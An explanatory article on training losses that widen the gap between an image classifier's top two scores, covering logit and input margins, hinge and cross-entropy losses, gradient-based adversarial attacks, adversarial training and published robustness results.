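# Training losses that widen the gap between a classifier's top two scores: effects on accuracy, robustness and the features used under attack

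## What is the gap between the top two scores, and how does an attack close it?

An image classifier, usually a neural network, assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. It computes a score for every class and predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to make a quantity called the loss small on a large set of labelled examples. Most classifiers are trained with cross-entropy, a loss that falls as the predicted probability of the correct class rises. A gap-widening loss contains a term that depends directly on the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class and falls as that lead grows.

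Much of the interest in losses that widen this gap comes from adversarial examples. These are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network misclassifies them. The alteration brings the correct class's score below another class's. A wider gap sometimes makes a classifier harder to fool, but because the attacker changes the input, much also depends on how fast the scores change with it.

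### From an image to a loss

A neural network that classifies photographs as cat, dog or fox turns the pixels into three raw scores, called logits, which can be any real numbers. For a photograph of a cat, the logits might be 3.0 for cat, 2.0 for dog and −1.0 for fox. The softmax function converts them to probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. The exponentials here are 20.09, 7.39 and 0.37, which add up to about 27.84, so the probabilities are about 72%, 27% and 1%. Softmax never changes the order of the classes, so the prediction is "cat" whether it is based on the logits or the probabilities.

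Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct class. For an image x with correct class y and logits z₁ to z_K, Khazem (2026), in *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models*, writes it as

CE(x, y) = −log [ exp(z_y) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) ]

For the cat photograph, the loss is −log 0.72, or about 0.33. A probability of 99% would have given 0.01. Splitting the logarithm turns the formula into log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − z_y, which depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to all three scores changes neither the probabilities nor the loss, so a logit of 3.0 is meaningful only in comparison with the others.

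### Two gaps in the output and one distance in the input

The top-two gap is the highest logit minus the second-highest. Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, call it the "logit gap", and anyone can compute it without knowing what the picture shows. The logit margin does require the label. It is the correct class's logit minus the highest of the other logits:

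m(x) = z_y − max over j ≠ y of zⱼ

Both numbers are 1.0 for the cat photograph because the prediction is right and dog has the second-highest score. The same network gives a second photograph of a cat, taken at dusk, scores of 0.5 for cat, 3.0 for dog and 2.0 for fox.

| | Daylight photograph | Dusk photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Logits (cat, dog, fox) | 3.0, 2.0, −1.0 | 0.5, 3.0, 2.0 |
| Prediction | cat | dog |
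| Top-two gap | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Logit margin | 1.0 | −2.5 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.33 | 2.87 |

The top-two gap is identical for the two pictures, although the network is right about one and wrong about the other. The logit margin separates them. As Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, point out, a network assigns an image to class y if and only if the logit margin for y is above zero. (At exactly zero there is a tie, which Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, count as an error.)

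Training with a loss that rewards the top-two gap could make a network more confident in a wrong answer. On the dusk photograph, raising dog to 3.5 and lowering fox to 1.5 would double the gap to 2.0. With the cat logit unchanged, the logit margin would fall to −3.0 and cross-entropy would rise to 3.17. Rewarding the logit margin would instead raise cat and lower dog. Networks that learn from their own unlabelled predictions have a similar problem. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that keep updating a classifier while it is in use, lists the accumulation of early errors as one of the two main ways such methods fail. Losses meant to improve accuracy or robustness therefore use the logit margin, which is calculated from the correct label.

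*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) is one sensible exception. It deals with language models, which choose each next token (a word or piece of a word) by the highest logit. The same prompt can yield different text depending on how many other prompts the hardware is processing alongside it, because this changes the order of additions and therefore the rounding, which can flip a near-tie. To make the choice stable, the paper's loss penalises a small top-two gap whichever token leads, and leaves correctness to the cross-entropy term. The labelled version would work against this aim, because pushing up a correct token that ranks third or seventh can bring it level with the leader and create a near-tie.

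Both of these gaps are measured in the network's output, whereas the input margin is a distance between images, the size of the smallest change to the input that alters the prediction. Ding and colleagues call that change the "shortest successful perturbation" and illustrate it with a picture that the network labels "panda" on one side of a line and "bucket" just across it. The line is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the correct class ties with a rival and the logit margin is zero. They set the input margin to zero for an image the network already gets wrong, since an attacker doesn't need to change it.

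Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, warn that the logit margin and the input margin are very different despite their similar names. One practical difference is that the logit margin of a deep network is easy to compute exactly, by running the network once and subtracting the second-highest score from the highest. Computing the exact input margin is intractable, because it means searching every direction in which the picture could change.

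### What counts as a small change

Which change is smallest depends on how size is measured. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, three per pixel, each between 0 and 1. A perturbation δ is another list of the same length, which the attacker adds to the image. A norm measures the size of δ as a single number, and research on attacks mostly uses two norms.

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make under the chosen norm. Xu and colleagues use ε = 8/255 for the ℓ∞ norm, a usual choice on small colour images. Colour values commonly run from 0 to 255 in whole steps, so this budget lets the attacker shift every value by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range.

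An ℓ2 budget allows different changes from an ℓ∞ budget. With ε = 0.5, an attacker could change only one colour value, by half its range, or could change all 3,072 values by a little over 2/255 each. The first change would be about 16 times the 8/255 limit in ℓ∞, though a person might see only an odd dot. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that neither norm is a perfect model of human perception, and Ding and colleagues add that commonly used budgets do not always keep changes invisible. A claim about robustness therefore applies only to a particular norm and budget, and a network that resists ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 may or may not resist larger changes or those allowed under another norm.

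### How an attack searches

Most attacks use the gradient, which measures, for each number in the picture, how fast some quantity would change if that number went up a little. Training also uses gradients, but it keeps the pictures fixed and changes the parameters to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the parameters fixed and changes the picture to raise the loss.

The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture and shifts every value by the full ε, up or down according to the gradient's sign. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses a stronger, repeated version called projected gradient descent. The attacker takes a small step, brings any value that has moved more than ε from its original back within that limit, then computes a new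 gradient and steps again. On the daylight photograph, the logit margin might go from 1.0 to 0.6 to 0.2 to −0.1. The attack succeeds when the margin turns negative, because the classifier then scores dog above cat, even though a person would still see a cat.

Attackers commonly maximise cross-entropy, but this can lead them to miss an input that changes the prediction. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a counterexample, shown here with ten classes. For one candidate image, the correct class has probability 0.11, one rival has 0.09 and the other eight have 0.10 each. The prediction is still right, and cross-entropy is 2.21. For another candidate, the correct class has probability 0.49 and a single rival has 0.51. The prediction is now wrong, but cross-entropy is 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore picks the first image and misses the adversarial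 example, while one who minimises the logit margin picks the second, because only its margin is negative.

### Estimating the distance to the boundary

The gradient of the logit margin also gives a rough value for the input margin. Write g for that gradient at the picture x. For a small perturbation, the margin changes almost in proportion:

m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + g·δ

where g·δ multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the perturbation and adds up the results. The attacker wants the right-hand side to reach zero with the shortest possible δ. Among all perturbations of ℓ2 length r, the one that lowers g·δ most points directly against the gradient, and it lowers it by r times the gradient's length, ‖g‖₂. The margin therefore hits zero when r‖g‖₂ = m(x), which gives

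distance to the boundary ≈ m(x) / ‖g‖₂

Elsayed and colleagues derive the general form, in which the norm in the denominator depends on the norm that measures the attack budget. For an ℓ∞ budget, the denominator uses the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The absolute values are summed because an ℓ∞ attacker can shift every input value by the full ε in its most harmful direction, and these small effects add up.

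Suppose the logit margin of the daylight photograph is 1.0 and its gradient has size 0.01 in each of the 3,072 entries, so no single colour value matters much. Together, the sizes add up to an ℓ1 norm of 30.72, so the estimated ℓ∞ distance is 1/30.72, or about 8.3/255. An attack with a budget of 8/255 would remove 96% of the margin. The ℓ2 norm of the same gradient is about 0.55, so the estimated ℓ2 distance is 1.8.

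For a linear classifier, one whose logits are weighted sums of the pixel values plus constants, the estimate is exact when there are two classes, because the gradient is the same everywhere. With more classes, the nearest boundary need not be the one with the runner-up, as Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) point out in *DeepFool*. In the daylight photograph, cat leads dog by 1.0 and fox by 4.0. If the difference between the cat and dog logits has a gradient of length 0.5, the boundary with dog is 2.0 away. If the difference between the cat and fox logits has a gradient of length 4, the boundary with fox is only 1.0 away, so the shortest attack changes the predicted label from cat to fox. The exact input margin of a linear classifier is the smallest ratio of logit gap to gradient length over all the rival classes.

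In a deep network the gradient changes from place to place, so the formula gives only a local estimate. DeepFool therefore treats the network as linear at the current picture, steps to the nearest estimated boundary, and repeats from there until the label changes. This procedure is greedy and may miss the shortest perturbation, but the perturbation it finds is an upper bound on the input margin. Because the formula divides the logit margin by the size of the gradient, a training loss that raises the logit margin increases the estimated distance only if the gradient grows by a smaller factor.

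### Training on attacked inputs, and measuring the outcome

The best-known defence puts the attack inside the training loop. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, looks for parameters θ that solve

minimise over θ: the average over examples (x, y) of [ the maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where L is a loss, typically cross-entropy. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the allowed change that hurts most. The outer minimum is ordinary training, carried out on the pictures that the attacker produces. For each batch the program runs an attack against the current network, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked pictures, then attacks the changed network, and so on.

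For a linear classifier with two classes, the inner maximum has an exact formula. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) shows that the worst ℓ∞ attack lowers every example's margin by exactly ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights, so training on attacked inputs amounts to ordinary training with that amount subtracted from each margin. Deep networks have no such formula. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) observe in *Lipschitz Thinking* that because attacks only approximate the inner maximum, training minimises something lower than the true worst-case loss. A low adversarial training loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the worst-case loss is also low.

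Researchers report several accuracies because the attacks they have tried may be weaker than the worst possible attack. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a named attack has altered them within the budget. The usual choice is AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that needs no tuning. Certified accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and with a mathematical proof that no change within the budget alters the prediction. One kind of proof combines the top-two gap with a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast the outputs can change with the input.

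Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 test pictures correctly. An attack flips 35 of those, so robust accuracy is 55%. A proof method succeeds for 40. The share that withstands every allowed change is between 40% and 55%, because an attack can miss a weakness and a proof method can fail on a picture that is safe. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the network is wrong about a picture, a certificate shows only that it stays wrong for every small change. Certified accuracy therefore counts a picture only if the network also classifies it correctly.

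### Robust and non-robust features

To describe what a classifier responds to in a picture, most later work uses the definitions in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry the animal looks. It labels two classes y = +1 and y = −1 and scales each feature so that its average is zero. A feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, so that it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if that average stays positive even after an attacker has chosen, for each picture, the allowed perturbation that lowers y·f(x) the most. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

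Suppose a classifier distinguishes cats from dogs, and an attacker can change the brightness of each pixel by up to eight steps. A cat's pointed ears may differ from the wall behind them by perhaps 100 steps, so the attacker cannot erase them. Now suppose that fur texture also makes a certain scattered set of pixels one step brighter than average in cat photographs and one step darker in dog photographs. No person would notice this pattern, but summed over thousands of pixels, it could identify a cat quite reliably. The attacker can darken all of those pixels from one step above average to seven below, so that the pattern now strongly indicates "dog" while the ears remain visible.

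Ilyas and colleagues point out that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other pattern that predicts the label equally well. Minimising a loss on clean pictures distinguishes between features only by how useful they are, whereas the inner maximum of adversarial training penalises reliance on features an attacker can reverse. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions would also count as non-robust a feature built by combining a useful robust pattern with a useless fragile one, which is not quite what people mean by the term. Whether a feature is robust also depends on the perturbation budget. At one hundred steps instead of eight, an attacker could reverse the ears too.

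## Which losses widen the gap, and what do they do that cross-entropy does not?

Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by exp(z_y) shows which logit differences cross-entropy depends on:

CE(x, y) = log [ 1 + Σ over j ≠ y of exp(−(z_y − z_j)) ]

Each term in the sum belongs to one rival class and shrinks as the correct class's lead over that rival grows. For the daylight photograph, the leads of 1 over dog and 4 over fox give terms of 0.37 and 0.02, so the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + 0.37 + 0.02) = 0.33. Wang and Scott (2023) prove in *Unified Binary and Multiclass Margin-Based Classification* that a loss can be written in terms of pairwise leads whenever it is symmetric between the classes and does not change when all the logits rise by the same amount. Schliserman and Koren, in *Multiclass Loss Geometry Matters for Generalization of Gradient Descent in Separable Classification*,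 bound the expected loss on new data for linear classifiers trained by gradient descent. Their bounds depend on the shape of the loss as a function of the pairwise leads.

Cross-entropy falls whenever the correct class's lead over any rival grows. But it depends on a sum over all rivals, and several distant rivals can add as much to that sum as one close rival. The same loss can therefore go with very different gaps between the top two scores, which is why a separate gap-widening loss can be useful.

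### Equal probabilities, unequal gaps

Suppose a network with ten classes gives the correct class a probability of 0.5 on each of two pictures. On the first, one wrong class has 0.45 and the other eight have 0.00625 each. On the second, all nine wrong classes have about 0.0556 each. Cross-entropy is −log 0.5, or 0.693, on both pictures. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the gap between the top two logits is log(0.5/0.45), or 0.105, on the first picture and log 9, or 2.197, on the second. Both predictions are correct, so these gaps are also the logit margins.

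Kobayashi, in *Large Margin In Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss*, separates the two influences by taking the runner-up out of the sum. With m for the logit margin,

CE = log [ 1 + exp(r − m) ], where r = log Σ over j ≠ y of exp(z_j − z_runner-up)

The quantity r is close to 0 when the runner-up is far ahead of the other rivals, and reaches its maximum of log(K − 1) for K classes when all the rivals tie. When the correct class has a probability of 0.5, r equals the gap m. With ten classes, a cross-entropy loss of 0.693 can therefore occur with any gap from just above 0 up to 2.197.

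The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the correct logit is p_y − 1, where p_y is the probability of the correct class. With respect to each rival logit, it is that rival's probability. On both pictures, a step of gradient descent therefore raises the correct logit by 0.5 times the step size. It also lowers the one strong rival on the first picture by 0.45 times the step size, and each of the nine weak rivals on the second by 0.056 times. If the logits could move independently, the gap would grow by 0.95 times the step size on the first picture and 0.56 times on the second. (In a real network they share parameters, so a step on one picture also moves the logits of others.) *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (Ou and Zhang, 2023) splits this gradient into a direction and an example weight, which is 1 − p_y for cross-entropy. Both pictures get a weight of 0.5, although the gap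 between the top two logits is 21 times smaller on the first.

### Losses that use the runner-up

The best-known alternative comes from support vector machines, which are classifiers that separate two classes with the widest possible margin. Crammer and Singer (2001), in *On the Algorithmic Implementation of Multiclass Kernel-based Vector Machines*, extended them to many classes. Their loss is the multiclass hinge:

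hinge(x, y) = max(0, 1 − m(x))

While the logit margin is below 1, the gradient of the hinge loss is −1 for the correct logit, +1 for the runner-up's and 0 for all the others, so gradient descent raises the correct logit and lowers the runner-up's. Once the margin reaches 1, both the loss and the gradient are zero and the example no longer influences training. The picture with one strong rival has a hinge loss of 0.895, so two of its logits receive gradients of magnitude 1. The loss is zero for the picture with nine weak rivals, so none of its logits receive a gradient.

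Another version, which Wang and Scott call the Weston–Watkins hinge, sums the shortfalls over all rivals instead of taking the largest. It gives the same values as the Crammer–Singer hinge on these two pictures, because at most one rival is within 1 of the correct class. On the dusk photograph, where dog leads cat by 2.5 and fox leads cat by 1.5, the Crammer–Singer hinge is 3.5, and a gradient step lowers only the dog score. The Weston–Watkins hinge is 3.5 + 2.5 = 6.0, and a gradient step lowers the fox score too.

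The squared hinge, max(0, 1 − m)², still reaches zero at a margin of 1, but its gradient is proportional to the shortfall, with size 2(1 − m) on each of the two logits. With one strong rival, the loss is 0.800 and the gradient has size 1.79. With nine weak rivals, both are still zero. At a margin of 0.9, the gradient would have size 0.2, against 1 for the plain hinge, so updates shrink near the target. On the dusk photograph the size is 7.0, so a single badly misclassified (or mislabelled) picture can outweigh many that fall just short of the target margin.

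An unbounded linear reward uses −m as the loss. The gradient is −1 on the correct logit and +1 on the runner-up's, whether the prediction is wrong, barely right or right by a large margin. It is as strong for the picture with nine weak rivals as for the one with a strong rival, but it is less effective because the nine rivals tie for second place. Lowering one of them doesn't change the gap, so only raising the correct logit widens it. This loss also has no minimum, because multiplying all the logits by ten makes any positive average margin ten times as large. The loss can also improve while accuracy gets worse. Margins of 0.5 and 0.5 on two pictures give an average loss of −0.5, whereas margins of 5 and −1 give −2, even though one picture is misclassified.

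Cross-entropy has a milder form of this last problem. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) study the highest average loss that an attacker can cause with a limited change to the data. They prove that for a class of losses including cross-entropy, a classifier with almost no robust accuracy can score better than one with perfect robust accuracy. An example without an attacker shows the mechanism. Suppose that, with two classes, one classifier gets each of 100 pictures barely right, at a loss of about 0.693 each. Another gets 99 of them barely wrong and the last one right with near certainty, which gives it a lower average loss of about 0.686.

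Softmax with an offset works differently. During training it subtracts a fixed number s from the correct logit, so that the network needs a larger lead to reach the same loss:

offset CE = log [ 1 + exp(s) · Σ over j ≠ y of exp(−(z_y − z_j)) ]

The gradient is that of cross-entropy with the correct logit lowered by s. With s = 1, the probability of the correct class in the loss drops from 0.5 to 0.269 on both pictures. The loss rises to 1.313, and the gradient on the correct logit grows from 0.5 to 0.731. Because exp(s) multiplies the whole sum over the wrong classes, the loss still treats the two pictures the same. The offset increases the gradient on both without concentrating it on the runner-up.

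| Loss | One strong rival: loss, gradient size on correct logit | Nine weak rivals: loss, gradient size on correct logit | Logits that move | When the gradient vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.693, 0.5 | 0.693, 0.5 | all | never, but it fades exponentially |
| Softmax with offset 1 | 1.313, 0.731 | 1.313, 0.731 | all | never, but it fades exponentially |
| Hinge | 0.895, 1 | 0, 0 | correct and runner-up | abruptly at a margin of 1 |
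| Squared hinge | 0.800, 1.79 | 0, 0 | correct and runner-up | gradually, by a margin of 1 |
| Linear reward | −0.105, 1 | −2.197, 1 | correct and runner-up | never, and it does not fade |

A loss that moves only two logits may make a deep network hard to train. In preliminary experiments, Kobayashi found that convolutional networks, a standard type of image classifier, did not train properly with the hinge or with a smooth loss that used the same two logits. Kobayashi attributes this to overly sparse gradients but gives no figures for these runs. The paper's method keeps cross-entropy and adds a term that evens out the rivals' probabilities, which shifts a picture with one strong rival towards the pattern with nine weak ones. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, this cut the error rate of a 13-layer network from 28.6% to 27.3%. Other methods add a margin term to cross-entropy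 or to adversarial training.

The hinge also has a theoretical defect that cross-entropy lacks. Wang and Scott cite an earlier proof that minimising a convex loss of the logit margin alone need not lead to the most accurate predictions. Suppose a blurred photograph shows a cat with probability 0.4, a dog with probability 0.3 and a fox with probability 0.3. If all three logits are equal, the hinge is 1 whatever the label. Raising the cat logit by a small amount t increases the average hinge to 0.4(1 − t) + 0.6(1 + t), or 1 + 0.2t. The hinge is therefore lowest at a three-way tie, while cross-entropy is lowest at probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, where the prediction is "cat". Adding cross-entropy to the hinge breaks the tie only if the hinge has less than a third of the weight of cross-entropy. The problem does not arise when one class has a probability above one half, so it probably matters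 little for clear photographs.

### Does cross-entropy widen the gap anyway?

There is a serious argument that cross-entropy needs no added margin term. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) study linear classifiers on separable data, meaning that some setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly. On such data, cross-entropy keeps falling as the weights grow but never reaches zero, so gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit. Only the direction of the weights affects the predictions, and Soudry and colleagues proved that this direction converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier.

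For two classes, let w be the weights and multiply each training input xₙ by its label, +1 or −1, so that w·xₙ is positive when the classifier is right. The maximum-margin solution ŵ is the shortest vector for which w·xₙ is at least 1 on every example. The closest example then lies at a distance of 1/‖ŵ‖ from the boundary, so the shortest vector gives the widest margin. After t steps of gradient descent, the weights are

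w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder

and for almost every separable dataset the remainder stays bounded while log t grows without limit.

This happens because the loss contains an exponential. When the weights are large, each example contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to exp(−w·xₙ), so an example with w·xₙ = 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much as one of equal norm with w·xₙ = 20. Late in training, the gradient descent updates are therefore almost entirely weighted sums of the examples closest to the boundary, called support vectors. The maximum-margin solution is also a weighted sum of support vectors.

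The result also holds for many classes, where the limit has the smallest total squared weights for which the correct logit leads every rival by at least 1 on every training example. That lead is exactly the condition for a Crammer–Singer hinge of zero. The ten-class example shows how the influence of the other rivals disappears. The two pictures start with the same cross-entropy, but if all their logits grow tenfold, it becomes 0.30 on the picture with one strong rival and about 0.000000003, a hundred million times smaller, on the picture with nine weak rivals. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Multiclass Data* (Ravi, Scott and colleagues, 2024) extends the result from cross-entropy to other multiclass losses that fall off exponentially.

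Mor and Carmon (2025) note in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* that a softmax loss with a different fixed offset for each class converges to the same maximum-margin classifier as plain cross-entropy. The offsets make no difference in the end because they stay fixed while the logit gaps grow without limit. Dividing the logit differences by a class-specific factor does change the final classifier, giving each class a minimum margin proportional to its factor.

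How much this helps in practice depends on how long training lasts. After t steps, the error in the direction of the weights shrinks like 1/log t, while the loss shrinks like 1/t. Going from a thousand steps to a million therefore cuts the loss by a factor of about a thousand but only halves the error in the direction. By contrast, the maximum-margin classifier minimizes a linear support vector machine's penalized hinge loss at finite weights, provided the penalty on the weights is small enough.

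Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Between passes 50 and 4,000 through the training data, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and the error on held-out pictures fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The error had already fallen to 9.1% by pass 400. Over the same period from pass 50 to 4,000, the held-out loss more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18, because growing weights increase the loss on every picture that remains misclassified. These measurements of loss, error and weight size fit the theory, but they don't include the margin itself.

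Soudry and colleagues report that in a follow-up, *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018), normalising the gradient at each step improves the rate of convergence to the maximum margin from 1/log t to log t/√t for the exponential loss. The follow-up also shows that losses with much heavier tails, which fall off only as a power of the margin, do not lead to the maximum-margin classifier.

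The optimiser also matters. In a small test by Soudry and colleagues, adding momentum to gradient descent did not change the limit, but Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, reached a different one. Fan et al. (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data*, prove that Adam converges to a solution that maximises the margin when the size of the weights is measured by their largest entry instead of their Euclidean length. A network trained with Adam may therefore maximise a different margin, which need not be the one that protects against a given attack.

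### How a maximum margin can be a poor one

In *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019) reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that cross-entropy can leave the boundary far too close to the data. But they derive it from the same theorem. The two results differ in how they treat the intercept, the constant that a linear classifier adds to its weighted sum.

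Soudry and colleagues analyse classifiers without an intercept. An intercept b is usually included by appending a 1 to every input and treating b as one more weight. The theorem still holds, but gradient descent then minimises ‖w‖² + b², whereas a standard support vector machine minimises ‖w‖² alone, a difference Soudry and colleagues point out. The distance from an example to the boundary depends on ‖w‖ and not on b, so gradient descent may converge to a solution with a smaller intercept but a larger ‖w‖, and therefore a narrower margin.

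A dataset of two points shows how severe this can be. Suppose one class has a point at (21, 1) and the other has a point at (19, 1). The best boundary is the vertical line where the first feature equals 20, one unit from each point. Weights of (1, 0) and an intercept of −20 produce this boundary, with outputs of +1 and −1 on the two points. The squares of these parameters sum to 1 + 400 = 401. Weights of (1, −10) and an intercept of −10 produce the same outputs, but their squares sum to only 1 + 100 + 100 = 201. Gradient descent converges to the direction of this second solution, whose boundary is tilted and passes about 0.1 from each point, a tenth of the best distance.

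The theorem of Nar and colleagues covers data like these, which lie in a flat subspace that misses the origin. If γ is the best possible margin, B the intercept and Δ_k the value that all the points share in each fixed direction k, then

margin from cross-entropy ≤ 1 / √(1/γ² + B² Σ_k Δ_k²)

Here γ = 1, B = −10 and the only shared value is Δ = 1, so the formula gives 1/√101, or about 0.1. Nar and colleagues argue that a poor margin becomes more likely as the data fill fewer dimensions, because there are then more shared values to add up. The formula alone does not establish this, since B also depends on the shared values. If the second feature were 100 for both points instead of 1, the limit would have weights of about (1, −0.2) and an intercept of −0.002, and the margin would be 0.98. When a shared feature is large, a small weight on it can do the job of the intercept. The harm is greatest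 when the shared values are moderate and the best boundary lies far from the origin.

The step size for the intercept matters too. Mor and Carmon show that gradient descent minimises ‖w‖² plus a multiple of b², where the multiple depends on the ratio of the step sizes for the weights and the intercept. In the original example, reducing the multiple from 1 to 0.01 would also raise the margin to 0.98. Subtracting the average from the data would fix the two-point example completely, but Nar and Sastry (2019), in *Persistency of Excitation for Robustness of Neural Networks*, explain that it would not work in general because only the position of the support vectors counts. These can lie to one side even when the whole dataset averages to zero, and nobody knows which examples they will be until training is over.

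Whether this explains the fragility of deep networks is much less certain. Nar and Sastry trained a two-layer network on two-dimensional toy data from six random starts, changing only the loss. Each time, the cross-entropy boundary passed far closer to the data than the squared-error boundary. Nar and colleagues trained a four-layer network to tell planes from horses in CIFAR-10 and looked at the features in its second-to-last layer, which feed the final linear classifier. When the network was trained with momentum, these features occupied only two of the 84 available dimensions. That satisfies one condition for a poor margin among the features, but does not establish that the margin among the images is also poor.

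To fix this, Nar and colleagues apply the loss to differences between examples from opposite classes, as log(1 + exp(−w·(xᵢ − xⱼ))). Subtraction cancels the intercept and all the shared values, and for a linear classifier gradient descent then converges to the true maximum-margin direction. In the two-point example, the difference is (2, 0), which gives the vertical boundary. In a deep network, this loss did not produce a wide margin in the input, so they switched to a squared loss that pulls the difference between the two outputs towards 1. With the squared loss, clean accuracy was 94.65%, against 93.65% for ordinary cross-entropy, and the network resisted two gradient-based attacks far better.

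That experiment changed both the pairing and the shape of the loss, so it cannot show that the intercept was the cause. Nar and colleagues concede that other losses also produce poor margins. They suggest that the first version failed because nothing in it limited how fast the features could change with the image. Without such a limit, a wide margin between features can correspond to a very small change in the pixels.

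## Why does a wider gap not by itself make a classifier harder to fool?

A network can widen the gap most easily by multiplying all its logits by the same number. For the daylight photograph of a cat, multiplying by ten gives logits of 30 for cat, 20 for dog and −10 for fox, which raises the logit margin from 1 to 10 and cuts cross-entropy from 0.33 to about 0.00005. But classes with equal scores still have equal scores after multiplication, so the decision boundary doesn't move, and an attacker still needs to make the same change to the picture.

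The estimated distance to the boundary doesn't change either, because the gradient of the margin also grows tenfold. In the earlier example the estimate becomes 10/307.2, which is still about 8.3/255.

Multiplying the weights and constants of a network's last layer by ten multiplies all its logits by ten. In a simple five-layer network without added constants or normalisation, making every weight 58.5% larger has the same effect, because 1.585 to the fifth power is about 10. Liu and Chan (2022), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness From The Perspective of Effective Margin Regularization*, point out that once a network classifies a training picture correctly, training can keep lowering cross-entropy by scaling up the logits while the boundary stays close to the picture.

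Many gap-widening losses can be lowered just by scaling up the logits, which leaves the input margin (the distance from a picture to the decision boundary) unchanged. With a target margin of 1, a picture with a logit margin of 0.1 has a hinge loss of 0.9, and multiplying the logits by ten brings that loss to zero. The target therefore constrains the input margin only if something else limits the scale of the logits, as the weight penalty does in a support vector machine.

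Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 photograph to which a ResNet-56, a common 56-layer image classifier, gives a logit margin of 10.2, meaning a probability of at least 99.96% for the correct class. Changing the photograph by an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07 reduces that margin to zero. Spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values, this is about a third of one brightness step each. They also show a network whose design limits how fast its logits can change. Its prediction provably holds for any change up to about 0.24, which by their formula takes a margin of only 0.34. That distance is more than three times the one that removed the ResNet-56's margin, even though the starting margin is 30 times smaller.

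### Dividing out the scale

Liu and Chan call their scale-free measure the effective margin. They consider networks built from piecewise-linear parts, whose logits are exact linear functions of the pixels in a small region around almost any picture. If w_j is the gradient of logit j at the picture x, then

effective margin(x) = min over j ≠ y of (z_y − z_j) / ‖w_y − w_j‖₂

Multiplying the logits by ten multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction by ten, so the effective margin stays the same. DeepFool uses this ratio to pick its first step. The ratio is the exact distance to the boundary only if the nearest boundary lies inside the region where the same linear formula holds. Otherwise it is an estimate, though Liu and Chan describe it as the actual distance.

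To increase it, they add a penalty to cross-entropy proportional to the sum of the squared lengths of the w_j. The penalty limits the gradients, so the network can no longer easily lower its loss by scaling up. They compare this with ordinary cross-entropy, adversarial training and L-Softmax, a margin loss that requires a picture's features to point more closely in the direction of the correct class's weights. They tried several strengths of weight decay (a penalty on the squared size of all the weights), so the table gives the run with the highest robust accuracy for each method.

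| Data and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under projected gradient descent | Mean effective margin on test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, cross-entropy | 96.5% | 48.4% | 1.31 |
| MNIST, L-Softmax | 98.0% | 60.6% | 1.91 |
| MNIST, gradient penalty | 97.5% | 87.6% | 2.24 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 98.7% | 92.6% | 2.34 |
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 55.8% | 4.2% | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient penalty | 69.8% | 16.4% | 0.70 |
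| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 63.6% | 32.6% | 1.03 |

The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.1 in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and by up to about 8/255 in CIFAR-10. With weaker weight decay, the CIFAR-10 network trained with cross-entropy reached 83.0% accuracy on clean images but only 0.5% under attack.

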